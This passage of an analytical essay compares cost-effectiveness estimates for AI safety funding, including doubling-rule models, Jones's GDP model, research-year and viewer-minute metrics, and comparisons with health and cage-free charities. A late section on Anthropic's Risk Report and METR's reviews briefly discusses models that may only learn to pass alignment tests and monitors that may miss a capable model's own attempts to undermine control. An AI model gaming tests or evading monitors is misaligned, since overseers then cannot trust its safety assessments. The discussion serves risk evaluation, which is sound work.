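| $30 billion | $8.3 million | $4.2 million |
| $100 billion | $28 million | $14 million |

If doubling spending removes only 1% of the risk, the median in the resilient-foods paper, then a millionth of extinction risk costs $4.2 million to remove at $3 billion of spending. The paper also credits each researcher with extra recruits, which roughly halves this price and brings it close to the published median. The calculator and the paper therefore use the same model of diminishing returns, but with different values for the percentage of risk that each doubling removes, which nobody has observed.

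The price is also inversely proportional to the baseline risk. The student's default was 0.75%, attributed to a group of forecasters called Samotsvety. A member of the group wrote in to say its estimate had been 25%. The student, who had used a language model to find sources, couldn't tell where 0.75% came from. Correcting the figure to 25% makes the same research 33 times as cost-effective.

Total spending is hard to estimate because x should include money that others have yet to spend. A safety technique developed this year will add to everything else the field has produced by the time it is needed. Denkenberger and colleagues' $3 billion was a forecast of that total. The ALLFED commenter now expects it to be much larger, especially if it includes the pay of safety staff at AI companies. If it reaches $30 billion, every price calculated at the $3 billion margin rises tenfold, so $1 million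 given today removes a tenth as much risk as the donor thought. Early donations may lose less of their effect if they attract other people to the field or if some work has to happen soon.

The curve is least reliable where spending is lowest. As x approaches zero, the value of the next dollar becomes infinite, which doesn't happen in any real field. Todd thought returns might even increase slightly over the first $100 million or the first 100 people. Another participant in the discussion doubted that a field without agreed methods had any easy wins, and wasn't sure that its early efforts, apart from recruitment, had done more good than harm. This also affects the resilient-foods comparison, where the rise in the ratio from 6 for the hundred-millionth dollar to 400 for the next dollar comes almost entirely from following the curve back towards zero.

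### The second percentage point

In a comment on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Todd gave a rough estimate that cutting existential risk by one percentage point might be possible for $10 billion, but that the next point might take more than $100 billion. With 8 billion people alive, the first point would save lives at about $125 each and the second at $1,250 or more. He calculated that risk reduction saves present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities as long as a percentage point costs less than $234 billion, so even the second point might still beat them, though no longer by a factor of ten or twenty.

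The doubling rule predicts that removing the first percentage point of risk will cost $10 billion and the second $100 billion if spending starts at about $1.1 billion. The first point brings total spending to about $11 billion and the second to about $111 billion, a tenfold increase each time. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so each doubling removes 0.3 percentage points. If all of that reduction comes off a 5% AI risk, k is 6%, which is within the range suggested for the career calculator. However, Todd was discussing existential risk from all causes and quoted Ord's estimate of one in six. Each doubling removes just under 2% of that total risk.

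Todd's numbers were guesses. Although 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on these risks, he thought a donor who cares only about the near term might reasonably prefer bed nets.

In *Impact List*'s terms, the first point costs $1 million per microprobability and the second at least $10 million. One price can't describe both.

### Spending a share of the whole economy

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a society should pay, rather than what the next charitable dollar buys. He considers a one-off risk of extinction from AI about a decade from now, which people can reduce by giving up some consumption until then. The basic version of his model gives no weight to future generations.

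Three inputs determine what the money does. The first is δ₀, the risk if nobody spends anything. The second is φ, the share of that risk that money could ever remove. The third is ξ, the effectiveness of spending, defined as the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on it. After spending the equivalent of G years of GDP, the remaining risk is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^G

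In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are 0.5, so half the risk can never be removed. Spending one year's GDP eliminates half of the rest, which lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%.

Jones values an American life at $10 million, which is about 180 years of average consumption and in line with the values US government agencies use. With these numbers, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would bring the risk down to 0.67%. The optimal share drops to 7.2% if ξ is 0.2. It also drops, to 12.5%, if ξ is 0.8, because society needs less money to remove most of the removable risk.

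Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing δ₀ between 0% and 2% and φ and ξ from almost the whole range between 0 and 1. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. Raising the maximum risk to 10% increased the average to 20.7%.

In a third of the basic runs, the best amount to spend was zero. By Jones's approximate test, even the first dollar isn't worth spending if the product of three numbers is below 1: ξ, the number of years of spending, and what people would pay to remove the whole removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Making either ξ or φ five times smaller lowers it to 0.6, and a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% lowers it to 0.3. The best amount can therefore be zero because the risk is very low, because spending is very ineffective, or because of a milder combination of the two.

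The baseline recommendation seems inconsistent with the value of life it assumes, at least in the March 2025 draft. Jones puts average consumption at $56,000 a person, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $88,000. This lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to include ten years of risk reduction but only one year of its cost. With all ten years of cost included, the product in the test is 0.3 instead of 3, and optimal spending in the baseline is zero.

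This would make the 8.1% much too high and the one-third share of runs with no spending too low. Some spending could still be justified, since either a 5% risk over the decade or a much higher ξ would put the corrected product above 1 again.

Jones's assumptions about effectiveness also differ greatly from those of the philanthropic models, though this isn't obvious from the inputs. In the baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, removes a quarter of a total risk of 1%, and the first microprobability costs around $8.4 billion. If each doubling of spending from $3 billion instead removed a fixed share of the risk, reaching $29 trillion would take about 13 doublings, and a share of 2.2% per doubling would remove the same quarter. The next microprobability would then cost about $9.7 million, nearly 900 times less than the first one in the baseline.

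The two curves give the same result for spending a whole year's GDP but different results for the first dollar. Jones's formula makes early spending only slightly more productive than later spending, while the doubling rule concentrates the gains at the start. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk is worth about $3.4 billion to 340 million Americans. The reduction is therefore well worth buying at the doubling rule's cost of $9.7 million, but not at the $8.4 billion implied by Jones's formula.

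## Estimates that avoid a probability of success

Every model so far relies on a guess about how much risk a given sum of money removes, and the guesses differ by factors of hundreds. Many people who fund or study AI safety think the guess isn't worth making. Some rely on judgement alone, while others measure something easier to observe, such as the years of research a programme produces or the minutes people spend watching a video.

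### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anybody had published cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities. His post, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, gave an example of the kind of answer he wanted, in which $10 million for some organisation would reduce extinction risk from AI by "0.01-0.1%". If he meant percentage points, that is 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as the top of the range researchers typically give in surveys. If he meant a share of a 5% risk, it is 0.5 to 5 times as cost-effective as the top of that range.

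Michael Dickens, who builds such models, answered that nobody could produce a figure like that with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. Someone could make an extremely rough estimate, but only by inventing the most uncertain inputs. Readers would disagree widely about those inputs, and changing them would radically change the result. Dickens still thought people underrate such estimates and should put more work into quantifying their beliefs.

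Dickens offered one of his own as a sample, comparing ordinary animal advocacy with AnimalHarmBench, a test of AI models, as ways of making a future superintelligence care about animals. He warned that the inputs were "extremely made-up". A commenter replied that the test had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed, which makes it about ten times as cost-effective as he had estimated. The commenter could correct the cost only because Dickens had written it down, and cost is usually the easiest input to check.

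Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and previously at GiveWell, added that the field changes too fast for estimates to stay useful. A line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. GiveWell can rely on much longer studies, such as one Zabel mentioned that took eight years, about two and a half times as long as ChatGPT had existed. She also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates, and that comparing them with GiveWell's raises hard philosophical questions, such as how many beings the far future will contain.

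An estimate that stays valid for a year is still useful to a funder making large grants that year. Zabel's argument is stronger against a public ranking that somebody has to keep up to date for a small audience. A commenter from Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects, pointed out that the largest funders gain little by publishing their analyses, and that criticism is awkward in a field where people know each other. These reasons help explain why public estimates are rare, but they don't show that they would be useless.

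Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a single ranking would fail but suggested estimating what an extra million dollars achieves under each of several stated worldviews. Rethink Priorities' 2026 model does part of this by including worldviews with different values, but it applies the same simulations of the AI fund's results to all of them. Nanda's approach would also need separate estimates for people who think alignment is easy and people who think it is nearly impossible.

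### Ten ways to set a threshold

Nuño Sempere, who built some of the earliest cost-effectiveness models of AI safety work, reviewed the alternatives in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, written for SoGive and published on the forum in 2026. He ruled out randomised trials because they would require many copies of the world, some with the project and some without. Shapley values, which divide credit for a shared result among its contributors, would require even more copies.

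On a smaller scale, an evaluator could compare the later careers of people who narrowly won and narrowly missed a research fellowship. Sempere thought such natural experiments were unlikely to help much because most projects involve too few cases. He also rejected checklists that add up points, since a project with twice the points isn't necessarily twice as valuable. He gave a "maybe" to estimating the risk reduction directly, but warned that people who try may end up distrusting their own figures.

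He recommended estimating intermediate outputs, such as research papers or mentoring, and adjusting for their quality. He also recommended sanity checks, such as asking whether an organisation is doing anything at all, whether another project is clearly better, and whether the price is absurdly high or low.

As a last check, Sempere proposed two limits on the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point. For the lower limit, he reasoned that funders who care about existential risk have perhaps $3 billion to $15 billion, face a total risk of 7% to 30%, and should be glad to spend everything to remove all of it. That works out at about $5.4 million per basis point, so they should eagerly fund anything cheaper. For the upper limit, he imagined paying 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 100% to zero. That costs about $3 billion per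 basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive.

An evaluator still needs a rough estimate of risk reduction to use these limits, and such estimates can vary widely, as they do for Rethink Priorities' 2023 megaproject. Sempere lists its price as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which would make it an excellent buy. But if the project spends $8 billion to $20 billion to remove 0.6% of a 5% baseline risk, the price is $2.7 billion to $6.7 billion per basis point, mostly above the upper limit.

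### Research years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that also runs programmes to bring people into the field, commissioned models that estimate an intermediate output in detail. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems harder to fool with inputs designed to trick them). For a full-time researcher, a year of work that begins t years from now counts as

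scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × chance of still being in the field × 0.8^t

Scientist-equivalence is how much an hour of the person's work is worth compared with an hour of a research scientist's. The last factor makes research 20% less valuable for each year of delay. A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the expected number without it.

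Suppose a student will become an average research scientist in eight years and has a 50% chance of staying in the field. If the topic's relevance and the student's productivity are both 1, a year of that future work counts as 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or 0.08 QARYs.

The models gave these results for seven real programmes. NeurIPS is a large machine learning conference.

| Programme | QARYs per $1 million | QARYs gained | Cost |
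|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS safety social | 29,000 | 150 | $5,200 |
| NeurIPS safety workshop | 3,300 | 360 | $110,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 390 | 26 | $65,000 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
| Student group | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
| ML Safety Scholars course | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 4.7 | 43 | $9 million |

The social event comes out at $35 per research year, about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the fellowship. It is hard to believe that one social event produced 150 years of research, and even if it did, a donor couldn't fund a thousand more. The models also don't count the fellowship's aims besides technical research.

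The ranking depends heavily on two judgements, one of which is the 20% annual discount. The modellers justify it by arguing that a field that starts a year earlier may have about 20% more researchers today. Others think the most useful safety research will require studying more advanced AI systems. If research instead became 20% more valuable with each year of delay, a year of research done eight years from now would be worth 26 times as much as the models assume, which would favour programmes for students over those for professionals.

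The other is relevance. The modellers also scored a hypothetical prize for work on making AI systems averse to seeking power. It resembles the Trojan Detection Challenge but has a more relevant topic and $15,000 less in awards. Its estimated benefit is 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the Challenge. The smaller award is unlikely to have raised the estimate, so the topic must account for the whole increase. The unit therefore already includes a guess about which research makes AI safer, even though the models never estimate a reduction in risk.

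The unit also gives no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so most of Founders Pledge's 2025 AI grants would score close to zero.

### Viewer-minutes

Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, set out to begin a "GiveWell for AI safety" and started with video because the data were easiest to get. They calculate

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

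The audience factor is 1 for a random person in the world and normally between 0.1 and 100, with higher values for more influential people. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys something important and is set at 1 for the average video by Robert Miles, an AI safety YouTuber. The message factor runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear.

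Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube about 8, but neither figure is adjusted for quality. Before that adjustment, Miles's channel produced about 32 minutes per dollar, based on about 31.6 million viewer-minutes and an estimated cost of $1 million. That is four times as many as YouTube promotion, a much smaller lead than the quality-adjusted figures suggest. Most of the rest of the apparent lead comes from the audience factor, which is 12 for Miles.

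Trazzi, whose channels were on the list, disputed his score. Abramovitch and Austin had given his short videos 18 adjusted minutes per dollar, but Trazzi calculated 389. He said they had undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten and put his costs at $24,000, when he had worked only four weeks on his grant at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch replied that unpaid work also has a cost and that the true figure was $26,000. If Trazzi is right about the viewing time and Abramovitch about the cost, the score is about 120.

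Viewing records can settle much of that dispute, but not the quality factors. For Trazzi's longer videos, the product of the three factors was 0.2 with Abramovitch and Austin's weights and 2.7 with Trazzi's own, more than 13 times as high. One critic of the framework objected that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos, which is some evidence that the videos affect what people do. If each does ten years of research that wouldn't otherwise have happened (an invented figure), the channel will have produced 30 research years for $1 million, somewhat more than the ML Safety Scholars course. The real number could be higher, because Abramovitch asked only about 50 people, or lower, because some of the three might have entered the field anyway.

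### From a research year to a reduction in risk

This extra step lets a donor compare a video with a student group, but not compare either with bed nets or cage-free campaigns. Those avert DALYs, while a research year averts DALYs only if it makes a catastrophe less likely, so the donor also needs to know how much it reduces that probability.

On Duffy's figures for the next few generations, a project is as cost-effective as bed nets if it removes 0.16 basis points of extinction risk per $1 billion. To match cage-free campaigns under the higher moral weights, it must remove 9.6 basis points. The student group produces 140 research years per $1 million, so each year must remove about 0.1 billionths of extinction risk to match bed nets, or about 7 billionths to match the campaigns. The Atlas Fellowship produces far fewer research years per dollar, so each one must remove 3.4 billionths to match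 bed nets, or about 200 billionths to match the campaigns.

Sempere's review contains guesses that can supply the missing number. He supposes that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, with 300 to 10,000 people working for an average of 3 to 7 years. Combining the extremes gives an absolute reduction of between 1.4 and 22,000 billionths per person-year of work. If a person-year equals one QARY, the Atlas Fellowship could be anywhere from less than half as cost-effective as bed nets to more than 100 times as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns.

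Even that range leaves out harm, because Sempere counted only the positive part of the community's effect. Sempere acknowledged that the total might be negative, since people close to the community helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If safety work has mainly sped up AI development, a programme that produces more research years per dollar also does more harm per dollar.

The estimates for videos leave out how much extinction risk each adjusted minute of viewing removes. At 200 adjusted minutes per dollar, a channel is as cost-effective as bed nets if each minute removes one part in 12 quadrillion of extinction risk, and as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns if each minute removes one part in 200 trillion. Both values are too small for anyone to have an intuition about, and no survey of viewers could distinguish them.

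### The number a donor uses anyway

Rethink Priorities points out that donors already rely on an unstated exchange rate between causes, and they also rely on an unstated value for the missing number. A risk-neutral donor who accepts Duffy's assumptions and gives to the student group instead of cage-free campaigns is acting as if a year of research removes at least 7 billionths of the risk. The Center for AI Safety's modellers make a similar case for explicit models because they think such models show people exactly where they disagree, for example about the relative value of research done now and research done later.

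A published number can still mislead. Rethink Priorities' team couldn't agree on defaults for its 2023 model, yet users relied on those defaults to compare causes. A break-even figure is less likely to mislead this way, because the donor must judge whether a research year removes more than 7 billionths of the risk. A donor who can't judge that still learns that the comparison with hens depends on it.

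Intermediate measures are useful within AI safety for the same reason that Founders Pledge's multipliers are useful within climate work. If two programmes produce equally relevant research, the risk reduction per research year is unknown but the same for both, so the programme with the lower cost per research year is better as long as the research does more good than harm.

### What a risk assessment can add

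Evidence about the missing number would have to connect safety work to the behaviour of real AI systems. AI companies now publish some assessments of that behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Roughly, it multiplies three likelihoods: that a model is misaligned, that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and that the safeguards would fail. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had previously rated the risk "very low".

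In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

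It would be easy to conclude from this that alignment work achieves little. Some invented numbers show why that doesn't follow. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, a misaligned model has a 0.1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards have a 50% chance of failing. The risk is

20% × 0.1% × 50% = 0.01%

Halving the chance of misalignment removes half a basis point of risk. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and everything else stays the same, the risk is 5%, and the same improvement removes 250 basis points. Alignment work can therefore have a very high return even when the risk today is low, provided that the work still applies to later models.

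The absence of a catastrophe so far is also almost no evidence of how effective past alignment work has been. If the chance of misalignment in the first example were 80% instead of 20%, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would fall only from 99.99% to 99.96%. There would probably have been no catastrophe whether alignment training had removed most of the misalignment or none of it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but judged it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, more capable models will raise it unless alignment or safeguards improve. That is a reason to expect a higher baseline risk, which would make a project that removes a fixed share of the risk worth more.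 But it doesn't show what share an extra $1 million would remove, because weak safeguards may mean either that nobody has yet done some fairly easy work or that researchers have tried and don't know how to do better.

A series of such assessments could eventually provide better evidence. If a new monitoring method cut the chance that safeguards fail from 50% to 10%, it would remove 80% of the risk whatever the other two probabilities were, as long as it didn't change them. If evaluators also knew what the method cost and whether the developer would have built it anyway, they could estimate the risk removed per dollar instead of guessing.

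Researchers can't yet measure these probabilities well enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. A monitor that catches 90% of the attempts to undermine control that researchers stage may catch far fewer of those a more capable model makes on its own.

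## The models on one scale

A donor can convert most estimates of risk reduction into the cost of reducing extinction risk by one basis point (100 microprobabilities). *Impact List*'s $1.2 million per microprobability becomes $120 million per basis point, and the $2.5 million median in the resilient-foods paper becomes $250 million.

If extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, lowering its probability by one basis point prevents 820,000 expected deaths. At $120 million per basis point, that is about $146 per life saved, counting only people alive today. *Introducing Impact List* gives $137, but the closeness is a coincidence because its figure also includes people not yet born.

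In the table, a dagger marks a figure that needs an assumption the modeller didn't supply.

| Estimate | Who chose the tractability figure | Chance of an effect; backfire | Effect size | Duration of the effect; future counted | Price per basis point | Price per present life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI megaproject, 2023 tool | The tool's team, as guesses it declined to endorse | 2.7%; 30% of effects are harmful | A fifth of the baseline risk† | A few decades; to 3023 | $6 billion† | $7,300† |
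| Duffy's scenarios 1 to 9 | Duffy, to cover a range of cases | 20% or 90%; 10% or 45% of effects are harmful | 0.5–150 basis points per $1 billion | Not separated; 120–180 years | $140 million to $5 billion | $170 to $6,100 |
| Frontier AI Fund, 2026 model | The modellers, after consulting experts | Not stated; at least 0.96 units of harm per unit of good | Not stated | Not stated; far more life than Earth could hold | None | None |
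| AGI safety, resilient-foods paper | The paper's team, adapting unpublished Oxford work | Not separated; no backfire | Doubling all work averts 0.1–10% of bad outcomes | A research career; the whole future, as a percentage | $250 million | $305 |
| *Impact List* | Language models | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated; 100 years | $120 million | $146 |
| 80,000 Hours figure | 80,000 Hours | Not separated | 1% of the risk† for $100 million a year | 30 years of spending†; present people | $300 million† | $366† |
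| Person-affecting estimate | Its author | Not separated | Risk falls from 1% to 0.99% for $1 billion a year | A century; present people | $100 billion | $122,000 |
| Jones's baseline | Jones | Certain; no backfire | A year of GDP removes half the removable risk | A single risk ten years away; present generation | $840 billion† | $1 million† |

The highest price is 7,000 times the lowest. Founders Pledge's AI grants and the research-year models are missing because neither comes with an estimate of risk removed.

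### What the daggers hide

The megaproject's figure of $6 billion per basis point is based on an assumed cost of $18 billion and on taking Rethink Priorities' 0.6% reduction as a share of a 5% baseline risk. With a 20% baseline, the same project removes a basis point of risk for $1.5 billion and saves the life of someone alive today for about $1,800.

Converting the 80,000 Hours figure to a cost per life took even more assumptions. The organisation had estimated that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* assumes that the spending would last 30 years, takes a 10% baseline risk from Toby Ord, and reads the ambiguous 1% as a relative reduction. The result is $375 per life with 8 billion people, or $366 with 8.2 billion. If 80,000 Hours meant a whole percentage point, the cost is $37, about a tenth as much.

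Jones's price is for the first microprobability a society buys, and the conversion to cost per life assumes that American spending protects everyone on Earth. If it protected only the 340 million Americans whose GDP funds it, the cost per life saved would be about $25 million.

The last column also assumes that every catastrophe would kill everyone and happen soon, which overstates the cost-effectiveness of alignment work. The person-affecting estimate is $122,000 per life on this scale but averages $9,200 per year of life, so each life saved gains only about 13 years, presumably because many people alive today would die of something else before the catastrophe. By comparison, a child saved by vitamin A supplements might gain 60 years.

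### Against health charities

GiveWell's average cost per life saved is $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for malaria nets. If we count only lives, alignment work is more cost-effective than supplements if reducing extinction risk by one basis point costs less than $2.9 billion, and more cost-effective than nets if it costs less than $4.5 billion. If we instead count years of life, with 13 for each person saved from extinction and 60 for each child saved by supplements, the threshold for supplements falls to about $620 million.

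*Impact List*, the resilient-foods median and the 80,000 Hours figure all meet even the stricter threshold. The megaproject and the person-affecting estimate miss both. None of these comparisons gives any weight to animals or the distant future, so whether an estimate meets the thresholds depends on how much risk the modeller thinks a dollar removes.

Baseline risk can also change the ranking when the effect is a proportional reduction in risk. With a 1% baseline instead of 10%, the 80,000 Hours figure rises to about $3,660 a life, slightly worse than supplements. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* describes its own result as good value by the standard of extra healthcare spending in rich countries, but not by that of the best global health work. It acknowledges that someone who thinks extinction is particularly likely, or sees easier ways to reduce the risk, might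 rank the causes the other way.

Denkenberger and colleagues made their own comparison with health charities, putting AGI safety at $16 to $12,000 per life, assuming 9 billion deaths, against $900 to $7,000 for the charities GiveWell had assessed. Their upper figure doesn't follow from the range they report for risk removed per dollar, which implies $11 to $5,600 per life. The wider range may be left over from an earlier version of the model. At $12,000, AGI safety would be less cost-effective than any charity in GiveWell's range, while at $5,600 it would be about level with bed nets.

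Both ranges leave out the chance that the work backfires. The paper argues that resilient foods and AGI safety could each do harm, and that there is no obvious reason to expect more harm from one than from the other. That is a reasonable simplification for comparing those two, but not for comparing either with malaria nets, which have very little chance of helping to cause an extinction.

Ordinary amounts of backfire wouldn't change the ranking. If harms cancelled 60% of the gains, the resilient-foods median would rise from $305 to about $760 per life, still far below the price for nets. But the March data for Rethink Priorities' 2026 model imply that harms cancel at least 96% of the AI fund's gains. Cancelling 96% would raise the resilient-foods median to about $7,600 per life. The 96% comes from simulations of a vast future, so $7,600 is not a reliable estimate. It does show that a price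 that leaves out harm is no use to a donor who counts only present people and thinks AI work does nearly as much harm as good.

### Against cage-free campaigns

By Duffy's figures for the next few generations, a basis point must cost less than about $104 million to match cage-free campaigns, using moral weights close to Rethink Priorities' own. The threshold rises to $1.6 billion with her lower weights.

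Three of the prices in the table, $120 million, $250 million and $300 million, fall between those thresholds. At each of these prices, which cause is more cost-effective depends on the moral weight given to a hen, so two donors who agree about everything to do with AI could still divide their money in opposite ways.

Outside the gap, the hens' moral weight doesn't change which option is more cost-effective. Under both sets of weights, the megaproject is less cost-effective than the campaigns, and Duffy's Scenario 10, at $14 million per basis point, is more cost-effective than they are. Duffy called Scenario 10 wishful, and most people would agree.

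If *Impact List*'s price were 14% lower, AI would rank ahead of hens even with the higher weights. The resilient-foods figure has a median of $250 million, but the average inputs give about $56 million. On the same evidence, a risk-neutral donor, who goes by averages, would fund AI over hens, while someone who took the median as the best guess would fund hens over AI.

### With a vast future counted

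In Rethink Priorities' walkthrough, a risk-neutral donor who counts the far future scores the AI fund about 5 × 10²⁵ times as high as GiveWell's. The AI fund would still be ahead if the donor divided its tractability by 10²⁴, so whether a grant removes one basis point of risk or a tenth of one doesn't affect which fund ranks higher.

However, a vast future multiplies harm as well as good, so a risk-neutral donor needs to be right about whether the effect is positive or negative but hardly needs to know its size.

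The AI and biosecurity funds protect the same future, so its value cancels when the two are compared. The AI fund's tenfold deficit therefore decides the comparison, even though it is tiny next to 5 × 10²⁵. Rethink Priorities warns that even small changes in each danger's share of extinction risk can shift significant portions of the budget.

### Inputs that move together

A modeller who doesn't know how hard alignment is usually gives the baseline risk one range and the effect of the work another, then samples from each independently. But both inputs depend on how hard alignment is. The harder it is, the higher the risk and the less research reduces it, from a good deal when alignment is easy to barely at all when it is hard.

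Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two cases are equally likely. In the easy world, the risk is 2% and a project removes 2% of it, or 0.04 percentage points. In the hard world, the risk is 50% and the project removes 0.1% of it, or 0.05 points. The project's expected effect is the average, 0.045 points.

Averaging the inputs first gives a mean risk of 26% and a mean effect of 1.05%. Their product is 0.273 percentage points, which is six times too high. The error comes from combinations that neither world contains, above all a 50% risk of which the project removes 2%. Running the simulation more times wouldn't help, because a quarter of the draws would still have that combination if the inputs are drawn independently.

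If the project costs $1 billion, a basis point costs $37 million when calculated with independent draws and $222 million when calculated correctly. The cage-free threshold with the higher moral weights is $104 million, which falls between the two, so using independent draws reverses the ranking.

Independent draws can also underestimate the average. The risk may be high in some worlds because developers neglected easy precautions, in which case extra work achieves most where the risk is highest. If the two effects in the example are swapped, so that the project removes 0.1% of the 2% risk or 2% of the 50% risk, the true average is 0.501 percentage points, nearly double what independent draws give. Derek Shiller's argument that money achieves little when alignment is either very hard or very easy fits the original example, where work achieves least when the risk is highest, only when alignment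 is very hard.

Rethink Priorities' 2023 tool treats its inputs as independent. Rethink Priorities listed this as a limitation and warned that the omitted correlations might be decisive. In one of its examples, projects to reduce extinction risk are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space. The harm would then fall on the largest populations, and the expected value of reducing extinction risk could become massively negative even if each input kept the same average. In another example, learning that shrimp matter a great deal also makes digital minds seem more plausible. The future might then hold far more minds than expected, so the discovery would raise the value of both shrimp welfare and AI work.

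A commenter spotted a related problem in how the tool compares causes. The tool draws new values for each project, even for inputs that the projects share, such as the extinction risk or the chance that an animal is sentient. One project's average can therefore come from runs with a high extinction risk and another's from runs with a low one. Over enough runs, this doesn't affect a risk-neutral ranking, because each average is still correct. But it obscures how confident to be that one project beats another, which a risk-averse donor may need to know.

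In the survey version of the resilient-foods paper, Denkenberger and colleagues were about 84% confident that the hundred-millionth dollar for resilient foods is more cost-effective than spending on AGI safety, and 98% confident for the next dollar. They calculated these figures from two independent submodels. Yet they also point out that preparing foods would stop being useful once AGI arrives, either because AGI destroys humanity or because it brings much better technology. The food work therefore has less time to be useful if AGI comes soon. Confidence would probably be lower in a model that drew the arrival date once and used it in both submodels, at least for the hundred-millionth dollar, where the lead is only sixfold.

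To fix this, the modeller first picks a scenario in each run, with alignment easy or hard and advanced AI arriving soon or late, and then draws every input to suit it. This takes more judgement, because someone must estimate how well a project works in each scenario instead of once overall. But researchers already argue about these questions, and an expert who can't name an average effect may have a view on what a project would do if alignment turned out to be hard.

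### Long-run effects on one side only

The other shared fault is that the models count long-term consequences for some causes but not others. The 2023 tool used a thousand-year horizon only for projects to prevent extinction. In Rethink Priorities' walkthrough of the 2026 model, GiveWell's fund saves no years of life after year 100, while nearly all the value of the catastrophe funds comes after year 500.

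Vasco Grilo objected to this in the discussion of Rethink Priorities' 2023 tool. When a critic complained that the tool's assumptions about projects to reduce extinction risk were too conservative, Grilo answered that loosening them would make the comparison worse, because a later cutoff adds value to those projects and none to the others. He argued that if long-run effects dominate, a model has to include them for health work too, and that comparing the two is of little use until it does.

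The critic replied that he was willing to count health work's long-run effect as a small change in economic growth, though he expected it to be negligible in most cases. He said anyone who disagreed should name a mechanism by which saving lives now has a disproportionate influence on the distant future.

Grilo pointed to an example that Carl Shulman had described. Saving a drowning child 10,000 years ago, when perhaps 7 million people were alive, added about 20 years of life directly. It also made the world economy very slightly larger, which brought all later development forward by around 1/500,000 of a year. With 7 billion people alive at the end of that period, the speed-up is worth about 14,000 years of life, or 700 times the direct benefit. Another commenter objected that speeding up development doesn't make extinction less likely, and that delaying the whole future by a year loses only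 about one ten-billionth of its value.

Both sides have a point, and rough arithmetic reconciles them. On Shulman's reasoning, one more person living for 60 years among 8.2 billion advances the world by about a quarter of a second. If a one-year advance is worth one ten-billionth of the future, that quarter-second is worth 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ of it. Saving the life with nets costs $5,500. At *Impact List*'s price, the same money spent on AI work would remove 5 billionths of extinction risk. If surviving the present danger secures the future, AI work is about six billion times as valuable as nets.

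Including the effect shrinks the gap from about 10²⁵ to under 10¹⁰, but it still leaves AI far ahead, which is the sense in which the critic meant the effect was negligible. Even the commenter who thought the tool undervalued long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰ agreed that the real ratio between the causes is far smaller than that, mostly because ordinary charity has long-term effects the tool leaves out.

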